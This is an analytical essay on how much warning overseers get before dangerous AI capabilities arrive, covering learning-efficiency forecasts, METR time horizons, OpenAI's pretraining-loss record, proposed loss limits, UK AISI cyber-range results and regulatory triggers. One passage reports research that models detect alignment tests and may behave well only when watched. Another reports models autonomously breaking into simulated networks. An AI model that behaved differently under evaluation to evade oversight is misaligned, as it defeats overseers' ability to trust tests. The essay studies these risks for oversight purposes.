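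Byrnes guesses that a system using this method could learn from scratch, on a single gaming graphics card, to think as well and as fast as a person. He expects the training to take a thousandth of the compute that developers used for language models in 2022. If Chinchilla is the comparison, that is about 6 × 10^20 calculations, which would take about 70 days on a card that does 10^14 calculations a second. He expects developers to spread the work over more hardware and finish in a couple of weeks.

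Byrnes's most important forecast for warning time is that the method would go from seeming irrelevant to producing superintelligence in zero to two years. A language model acquires human skills easily by imitating human text, but this gets harder near the top of the human range. Byrnes's learner would be more like AlphaZero, which started from random moves and then passed the best human level with little extra effort. The learner would look unimpressive for most of its development. Once it could do useful intellectual work, developers could add more artificial neurons, run it faster or let copies share what they learned. He thinks a single training run might take it from seemingly irrelevant to superintelligent, perhaps within a week.

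Byrnes also thinks the developers might never release an early version. Research this cheap doesn't depend on revenue, and an engineer could achieve more by improving the system than by turning it into a product. Overseers would then have no user complaints to learn from, and staff might not be using the system at work either.

The brain shows that an efficient learner is possible, but it is weaker evidence about the hardware, since nobody knows how much of what happens in a neuron a computer would have to reproduce. It provides hardly any evidence about the two years, for which Byrnes relies on being unable to think of anything that would hold back a system already doing impressive work. The need for real-world experience might hold it back. To learn in two weeks what a person learns in 18 years, a system would have to take in experience at about 470 times real time. Books, programs and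 simulations could supply experience that fast, but copies that learned from patients or business partners would still have to wait for them to respond. Byrnes would answer that a superintelligence doesn't need to know everything at the start, because it can work out what it lacks. That answer seems hard to dispute for attacks on software.

Byrnes responds to the objection that somebody should have found such a profitable idea by now. He points out that people could have invented wheeled suitcases and Bitcoin much earlier than they did. He adds that many mathematical proofs were hard to discover but look elegant in hindsight, and he thinks the brain's method could be similar. These examples show that a simple idea can go undiscovered for a long time, but they don't make it likely that this one exists.

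### Saving data by spending compute

The LessWrong essay that answers Byrnes accepts that much more efficient learners are possible but argues that training them would still take a lot of compute. Most known ways of saving data use more compute for each example. A larger network learns more from a given text, but each training step takes more compute. A world model lets a system practise in imagination, but all of that practice uses compute too. Kim and colleagues got more out of a fixed text by training several models on it instead of one.

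There are exceptions, such as training on patterns from cellular automata, which reduced both the text and the compute that a language model needed. According to the essay, developers will probably use up such easy gains, and further reductions in data will then require more compute. The essay argues that the brain's learning rule probably wouldn't change this, because it evolved to suit slow, noisy cells that communicate mostly with their neighbours, and computer chips don't have those limits. Researchers have also spent more than a decade looking for replacements for Adam, the standard method of adjusting a network's parameters, and have found only modest improvements.

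The essay concludes that training a human-level general AI would take at least a thousand times more compute than one gaming card can provide. If so, governments that track large data centres would still know where such training could happen.

Byrnes replied that he bases his estimate mainly on how much computing the brain does, and only partly on how little data it needs. This is fair, and it makes the dispute one about neuroscience. In 2021, researchers found that imitating a detailed simulation of a single cortical neuron took an artificial network of five to eight layers, which suggests that the brain does a lot of computing. Byrnes thinks most of that detail is irrelevant, like the detail in the 22-parameter model engineers need to describe the physics of a transistor that only has to switch on and off. Neither side can settle this until someone knows how the cortex works.

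A thousand cards would cost a few million dollars, which thousands of companies, universities and criminal groups could afford, so needing that many is less reassuring than it may seem. The essay gives only a lower limit, though, and tracking the largest data centres would protect people much better if the true factor is closer to a million. The essay also accepts that the finished system might run on a single card. If so, anyone who stole it could use it without a data centre.

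Bouchard (2025), in *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI*, agrees with Byrnes that something fundamental is missing but differs in emphasis. The post lists six problems that researchers must solve before AI can think and learn like a person: hierarchical planning, continual learning, learning from video, data efficiency, generalisation and reliability. Bouchard holds that language models have made no progress on any of them, and that reaching artificial general intelligence will take as long as solving them all.

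The claim of no progress now looks wrong. A year later, GPT-6 Astra learned unfamiliar games in fewer moves than people typically needed, and Dreamer 4 had learned to find diamonds in Minecraft mostly from video. The games are simple and Dreamer 4 rarely succeeds, but these results are signs of at least some progress. Bouchard's claim that nobody can predict how long basic research will take is more convincing, but it means a breakthrough could come early as well as late.

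Even if Bouchard is right that the wait will be long, it only counts as warning time if there are signs of danger during it. Byrnes guessed in 2025 that human-level AI was probably 5 to 25 years away, but he expects almost no warning when it comes. People could use a long wait to study how to control such a system or test it safely, but they would have to do this before anything alarming had happened.

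### Who would have the better learner

How much warning a more efficient learner leaves also depends on who has it. Tucker and colleagues call the leftward shift of the learning curve the access effect, because it lets more people reach a given level of performance. They call the upward shift the performance effect. Suppose a leading company has 1,000 units of data on some kind of task and a small group has 50. One dangerous skill takes 400 units to learn, and a more dangerous one takes 5,000. At first, only the company has the first skill and nobody has the second. Then both get a learner that is ten times as efficient. The small group's data is now equivalent to 500 units, so it gains the first skill. The company's data is equivalent to 10,000, so it gains the second as soon as it retrains.

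The access effect shortens the time between the leading company getting a skill and many others getting it. Overseers have already seen the skill by then, and may have had years to study it in the leader's models and build defences. Tucker and colleagues give the example of deepfakes, which would be far less disruptive if each one took thousands of hours of video. By 2020 one system needed as few as 32 frames. The researchers add that defenders also benefit from better learners, so the overall danger depends on whether defences improve and spread as fast as attacks.

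The performance effect is worse for warning time, because no weaker actor or earlier model has shown the new skill. The effect can also be hard to see in test results. If a system performs each step of a task correctly with probability *p*, it completes an average of *p*/(1 − *p*) steps before its first error. Raising *p* from 99% to 99.9% increases this from 99 steps to 999. The success rate of an attack that takes 500 correct steps in a row would rise from less than 1% to about 61%, while the score on a test of single steps would rise by less than one percentage point.

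If automated research finds the better learner, the performance effect would probably come first. A large company would have the method, the data and the compute, and would want to keep the method secret. Overseers would have only a few places to watch, and faster research would itself be a warning sign. But they might have little time between the company's discovery and its next training run. The access effect would follow if the method leaked. That could happen quickly, because a learning algorithm may fit into a few hundred lines of code and is much easier to steal than a vast dataset.

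In Byrnes's scenario, both effects would happen at almost the same time. He expects that once the method is known, tens of thousands of people and organisations around the world could train a superintelligence from scratch. Regulators used to supervising a handful of companies would be watching the wrong places. If the LessWrong essay is right about compute, far fewer could do it at first, and the number would grow as chips got cheaper.

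Systems that learn from fewer examples could also help overseers directly. Tucker and colleagues point out that human judgements of an AI's behaviour are an especially expensive kind of data. A more data-efficient system would need fewer of these judgements to learn what people approve of, so careful supervision would be cheaper. However, developers who need less data may collect less, and a smaller dataset contains fewer of the unusual situations in which a system might misbehave. Developers would then have to look for those situations deliberately.

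## What overseers can see and how long they have to act

Overseers can make a rough estimate of how long they have to respond to present systems. Let *G* be the distance from the first detectable sign of a skill to the dangerous level, on any scale that measures the skill, and let *v* be the rate of progress along that scale. If overseers notice the sign only after a delay τ, the oversight window is

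*W* = *G* / *v* − τ

The warning time *W* is *G*/*v*. Overseers can act in time only if *W* is at least *R*, the time their response takes.

Doubling the speed of progress cuts the time to act by more than half, because the delay stays the same. For instance, 24 months of warning and a six-month delay leave 18 months to act. At twice the speed, 12 months of warning and the same delay leave six months.

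*R* depends on who responds. A company can suspend a model within days. SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, took effect in January 2026, a year after legislators introduced it, which is fast for a law. A need for data affects the formula mainly through *v*, and it lowers *v* only where the data are slow to get.

### From an hour's work to a month's

METR's "time horizon" is probably the best-known scale for *G*. METR times people on a large set of tasks, many of them in software, and gives the same tasks to a model. The model's time horizon is how long people take to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. Nobody knows what time horizon would make a model dangerous, but suppose, for illustration, that the first sign of danger is a time horizon of one hour and the dangerous level is 167 hours, about a month of full-time work. Models would have to double their time horizon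 about 7.4 times to reach the dangerous level, since 2^7.4 is about 167.

| Doubling time | Warning time | Window after a six-month delay | Time to spare if the response takes a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 52 months | 46 months | 34 months |
| 4 months | 30 months | 24 months | 12 months |
| 3.5 months | 26 months | 20 months | 8 months |

METR originally estimated a doubling time of seven months, and an estimate based on models released since 2024 is 3.5 months. The four-month figure comes from Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which retells an MIT Technology Review report on the plot METR updated in November. Models' time horizons passed one hour in early 2025. If they have doubled every four months since then, about 22 of the 30 months are already gone.

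The table assumes a constant doubling time. If the first doubling took four months and each later one took 10% less time than the one before, the warning time would be about 22 months instead of 30.

Overseers know the speed of progress better than the current level. METR treats the time people need for each task as exact, although some estimates are based on few attempts and nobody has completed some of the tasks. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) redid the analysis treating these times as uncertain. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the time horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. That is 1.2 doublings, or nearly five months if the horizon doubles every four months, so overseers who believed they had eight months left might have as few as three or as many as thirteen.

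A 50% success rate may also be the wrong standard for a dangerous skill. An attacker whose model succeeds one time in five has an 89% chance of at least one success in ten attempts, provided the failures don't expose the attack.

But the tasks may also overstate how well models do messy work. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes METR's November update, and its full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America, METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. In one of them, models had to design new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's staff did not consider any of the designs useful. METR still rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this kind of task, while models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". OpenAI has also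 found that its models do worse on real tasks from its employees than on METR's original set.

The time horizon probably overstates how close we are to dangers that depend on judgement, such as running a large organisation. It is a better guide to attacks on software, which are easier to check.

### Thirteen models and a bend in the line

Pretraining loss could give an earlier sign, because a developer can measure it before a model goes through RL and before anyone uses it. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's own record in *Perplexity and Intelligence* in November. He argues that most modern AI techniques harness an intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a predictor on a very large body of data. He therefore sees progress in prediction as the key to understanding progress in AI.

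The measure is easy to compute. As Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains, a tester shows the model a text and looks up the probability that it gave to each token that actually came next. The loss, or log-perplexity, is

*L* = −(average of ln *p*)

so *e*^−*L* is a kind of average probability that the model gives to the right token. OpenAI used a fixed sample of code from its own codebase that it had kept out of training. The losses below come from a summary in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), and the last column follows from the formula.

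| Model or level | Loss | Average probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| A model that began to produce major results in mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
| Range where Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | About 50% |

Cotra and Denain's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), an analysis for METR, covers 13 models. It found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. The ratio depends on how one fits the trend lines, and Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) gives METR's range as four to ten.

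The new rate would give overseers much less warning time. The loss would fall from 0.76 to 0.70 in less than five months, compared with 2.7 years at the old rate.

However, the bend may come from work that OpenAI should have finished earlier. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, points out that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described the model that arrived around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this reading, OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied two years of ordinary human research, and then used computing power it had already accumulated. gw doesn't claim to know this is right, but calls it the hypothesis that others have to beat.

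The earlier part of the record fits this explanation well. Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) that pretraining hardly improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Anthropic's loss record, published on December 4, fits too. According to Techkoll, METR thinks Anthropic's loss has also fallen faster in 2026, though the change is less clear, partly because the loss had kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was fairly flat. The two companies used different test data, so their numbers aren't directly comparable.

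If gw is right, averaging the delayed years with the fast months would give a fairer estimate of the rate. Two years at 0.022 a year and nine months at 0.156 a year give a total fall of about 0.16, or 0.06 a year. At that rate, the step from 0.76 to 0.70 would take about a year. Overseers would have more than twice as long as at the recent rate, but much less time than they would have expected in 2025.

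Toby Ord suggested that the bend may be an artefact of measurement. OpenAI tested its models on code, and developers have trained recent models more heavily on code. Mowshowitz doubts that this explains the bend, but adds that OpenAI admits its sample was small and that a change in how its models split text into tokens might also have affected the early figures. Patel and Han avoided loss on a fixed text for much the same reason.

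None of these explanations rules out further acceleration. According to overfeed.news, Pachocki thinks many fundamental advances in pretraining could conceivably come in quick succession as soon as 2027.

### Higher scores at the same loss

Loss is much less useful for detecting skills that a model learns through RL. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3. They had roughly the same pretraining loss, but their capability scores were 127 and 149, and much of the gain came from RL. Epoch AI estimates that the best models improve by 16.6 points a year, so the 22-point difference is about 16 months of progress. An overseer who watched only the loss would have missed nearly all of that gain.

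In 2026 the mismatch went the other way. The loss fell much faster, but neither Epoch AI's index nor METR's own shows a break at the same time. METR offered a possible explanation in a research note on December 5, which Techkoll describes. Models also differ in how well they use extra output tokens, for example to reason at length before answering. Better use of those tokens can raise test scores even when the loss hardly changes, and the contributions of lower loss and better token use to progress in OpenAI's models have varied over time. METR presents this as a hypothesis, and such notes get less review than its research reports.

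The explanation implies that a fast fall in loss might be an early sign of abilities that RL has yet to bring out. The fall might also mean that loss on OpenAI's code has become a poorer guide to what people care about. Another year of results should help to distinguish the two, but that would be too late for an overseer who needs a year to respond.

Overseers can also misread scores by mistaking a one-off improvement for a lasting change of speed. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread begun in 2024, nostalgebraist later looked at the leading companies separately. OpenAI's rate of improvement roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, while Anthropic's showed no such change until late 2025. nostalgebraist therefore asks whether the acceleration that METR found at Anthropic is the same benefit of RL arriving later. If it is, *v* doubled once at each company and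 might now stay where it is. If AI-driven research caused the acceleration, *v* could keep rising, and any window that overseers calculate today would be too long.

### A limit that progress would have to wait for

Pachocki published the loss record partly to support a proposal, which Kaplan (2026) describes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Each company would adopt "common limits" based on loss and other measurements, and commit not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a particular milestone. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*, Pachocki had already argued that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer.

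Such a limit would let overseers rely less on the formula, because development would stop at the limit until their response was ready, however fast the company got there. Without it, they have to finish their response before the skill arrives, so a mistake about *v* can be disastrous.

Mowshowitz collected several reactions. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, hoped the field would agree to common limits, and Ajeya Cotra of METR called loss a natural measure for them. Another METR employee, Tenobrus, was unsure that loss was exactly the right measure but preferred it to compute, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently. Unlike a limit on compute, a limit on loss would catch such gains if they improved pretraining.

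Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed the data but had reservations about the limit. Large-scale RL has greatly improved models while hardly changing their loss, so a company could stay below the limit and still build a much more capable model. According to Lorica, Anthropic also warns that a limit on pretraining would encourage companies to get more out of RL, which has alignment problems of its own. Companies could also spend the waiting time finding better ways to train. One that did might go far past the limit in its first training run after the wait, and overseers would have no intermediate model to study.

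Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* gives the best available estimate of how much progress would continue under a loss limit. It covers 19 open reasoning models from January 2025 to July 2026, with between 8 billion and a trillion parameters. Ivanov fitted a linear relation that predicts a model's score on Epoch AI's index from its loss and release date. At a fixed loss, scores still rose by 6.9 points a year, which is 52% (95% confidence interval 35 to 75%) of the 13.3 points a year for the best open models overall.

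If the result carries over to the leading closed models, a limit on loss could at most halve the speed of progress and so double the warning time. That would be a large benefit, but it falls short of the proposal's aim of stopping progress. Ivanov is unsure whether the result does carry over, especially once companies that can no longer improve pretraining put all their effort into RL. The proposal also allows for "other measurements", and a test of finished models would be the obvious one to add.

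Companies could also game the measure. In Ivanov's extreme example, a model that never outputs the letter Z has infinite loss but can be arbitrarily capable. More subtly, a company could leave out training text that resembles the test. Ivanov got much the same answer from three different mixtures of web text, code and other material, which suggests that an outside body could partly prevent gaming by testing models on several kinds of fresh text and keeping its choice secret until the test.

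### Five months between two networks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) provides one of the few observations of how long overseers have to act on a dangerous skill. It builds simulated company networks, called cyber ranges, and tests whether a model can break into them without human help. In April 2026, it reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete AISI's simulation of an attack on a small, weakly defended network. The institute then built a series of harder ranges with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre.

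On December 1 the institute announced that two models had solved the hardest of these. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) says this network has stronger security controls than the April one and no deliberately planted way in. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, while the two newer models succeeded in every completed run. *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Cracks the UK's Toughest Cyber Test in Five Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports 11 of 11 for GPT-6 Astra and 12 of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra.

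The announcements were about eight months apart, but anyone outside government who took the April report as the first sign had less than five months before the skill existed. ARC Prize published scores for GPT-6 Astra at the start of September, so a model that could probably solve the harder network existed by then. The public did not learn of this ability until December.

Evaluators could hardly have been much quicker. Faisal reports that experts spent five months building the hardest range and that the institute expected it to remain unsolved for some time, but the models solved it on their first attempt. If work on it began after the April result, the range would have been ready in September at the earliest, about when GPT-6 Astra appeared. The time needed to build such a test is part of τ, and here it used up nearly all the warning time.

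GPT-5.6 Sol's failures didn't show how close the next model was. A model can improve steadily while its pass rate stays at zero, as happened in the factory puzzles that Sun and colleagues used. The institute might have seen more if it had scored how far into the network each model got, although partial scores were also an unreliable guide in those puzzles.

The test also differed from a real attack, and Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) lists the main differences: OpenAI's safeguards against misuse were off, no security team was watching, and an error in the setup gave the model a head start. The result therefore doesn't show that a member of the public could use the released model to break into a real company. A defended network would be harder to break into, so the model may still be some way below the dangerous level, but nobody has measured how far.

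Cost is unlikely to protect anyone in the meantime, since the fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that, after the result, the National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their resilience now. A small company might replace its weakest systems in a few months, but a hospital or an electricity network that depends on old equipment would probably need years. Even if overseers had noticed everything in April, *R* would have been longer than *W* for the hospital and the electricity network.

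### What would set off a response

Overseers usually need an agreed trigger, meaning a measurement or event that obliges somebody to act. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama, Chen and Xu, 2026), a guide for staff at AI companies, covers California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, Illinois' SB 315 and the European Union's Code of Practice. Companies also have their own policies, and several people have proposed further limits. The table shows which ways of gaining a skill each kind of trigger would catch.

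| Trigger | Learning from the input | Synthetic data | Self-play and other RL | Models used only inside a company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | No | Partly, where the rules count the compute that generates the data | Partly, where the rules count RL compute | Only if the rules apply before release |
| Access before release | Only if testers supply the right material | Yes, if a test covers the skill | Yes, if a test covers the skill | No |
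| Company evaluation schedule | Only if testers supply the right material | Yes, at the next scheduled test | Yes, at the next scheduled test | Yes, if the schedule follows development |
| Limit on pretraining loss alone | No | Partly, if the data improve pretraining | No | Only if the company reports them |
| Limit on compute for capability work | No | Yes, if inspectors can identify that compute | Yes, if inspectors can identify that compute | Yes, if inspectors have access |

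Compute thresholds have the shortest delay, because a developer knows roughly how much compute a training run will use before it begins. EU law presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10^26, and counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards the total. The European Commission's guidelines also count compute used to generate training data.

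A compute threshold mainly determines which developers have to follow the rules. Once a company's models are above it, another month of self-play on attacking software triggers no new requirements. A system that learns much more efficiently could also stay below the threshold. Byrnes imagines a training run on a gaming graphics card that would use about 6 × 10^20 calculations, less than a ten-thousandth of the compute that triggers the EU rule.

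Testing before release measures the skill itself, so it makes no difference whether the model learned from people, synthetic data or practice. Government institutes in Britain and the United States already test some models this way under voluntary agreements. But testers need a suitable test ready when the model arrives, because they might have only a few weeks before release, and AISI's hardest range took far longer than that to build. They would also miss skills that a user later teaches the model by putting documents in its input.

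Models may behave differently when they recognise a test. In *Measuring alignment eval tells*, Girit, Hariharan and Shor (2026) had AI investigators explore 19 alignment tests and 36 capability tests. Recent models are better at telling the two kinds apart, often because they detect an environment that looks fake or a task that looks like a trap. A model that can do this might behave well only in the alignment tests. Overseers could then measure its skill correctly but be wrong to trust the model with it.

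Companies can assess models earlier, because they can schedule assessments around development instead of release. The policy Anthropic adopted in 2024, for example, required a full new assessment once effective compute had grown fourfold or six months of fine-tuning and other improvements had accumulated. Six months is a long interval at the present pace. If models' time horizons double every four months, they grow by a factor of 2.8 between two such assessments. The company also decides what the results mean and when to announce them.

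Several proposals would slow development directly. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has argued that the industry must pace frontier development, and Pachocki links to his essay when he calls for shared safety measures. One way to do this would be to limit the compute that companies use to make models more capable. That would require defining which work counts, and Westover and Sheffield (2026) offer a definition in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* They would rather the definition be too broad than too narrow, since companies would relabel their work to escape the limit. They would exempt much safety research. They would also exempt outside access to models, partly because it spreads information about what models can do.

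Of these triggers, a compute limit best suits the current ways of working around a data shortage. Generating text, making millions of attempts at a task and practising inside a world model all take a lot of compute, so a limit would slow them. Inspectors would need to look inside the data centre to tell this work from serving customers. The limit would do little to stop researchers from finding a new learning method through small experiments. Westover and Sheffield treat work that takes little compute as negligible, which is reasonable for today's methods but would be a mistake if Byrnes is right.

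### Models that never leave the company

Most public evidence comes from released models, but a company can use a model internally for months before releasing it, or never release it. OpenAI's loss record includes an internal model that predicts text better than GPT-6.2 Astra. Such a model could already be writing code or running experiments, and outside evaluators would have no release date to prepare for.

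A case from July 2026 shows that a company's own staff can act on problems found during limited internal use. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for long-running tasks and made available to a limited group inside the company. People saw failures that none of the tests before deployment had captured, and OpenAI paused access. Before restoring limited access, it used the failures to build new tests, improved the model's alignment, added monitoring of whole sequences of actions, and gave users more control.

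The company could respond quickly because the people who saw the problem could also switch the model off. In the formula, both τ and *R* were small. But the tests gave no warning of the failures, which appeared only once people were using the model for real work. Waiting for failures to appear in use is reasonable when early failures are minor. It would be much riskier with a model that could do serious damage the first time it misbehaved, or one skilled enough to hide what it was doing.

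Outsiders depend on what the company tells them. California's SB 53 partly addresses this by requiring large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule. They must also report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it puts lives in imminent danger. But a new skill that has not yet harmed anyone would generally not count as an incident, so officials might first hear of it in the next summary. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved AISI's hardest network and GPT-6 Astra always did, and ARC Prize listed the two models 55 days apart, which is less than the default three months between summaries.
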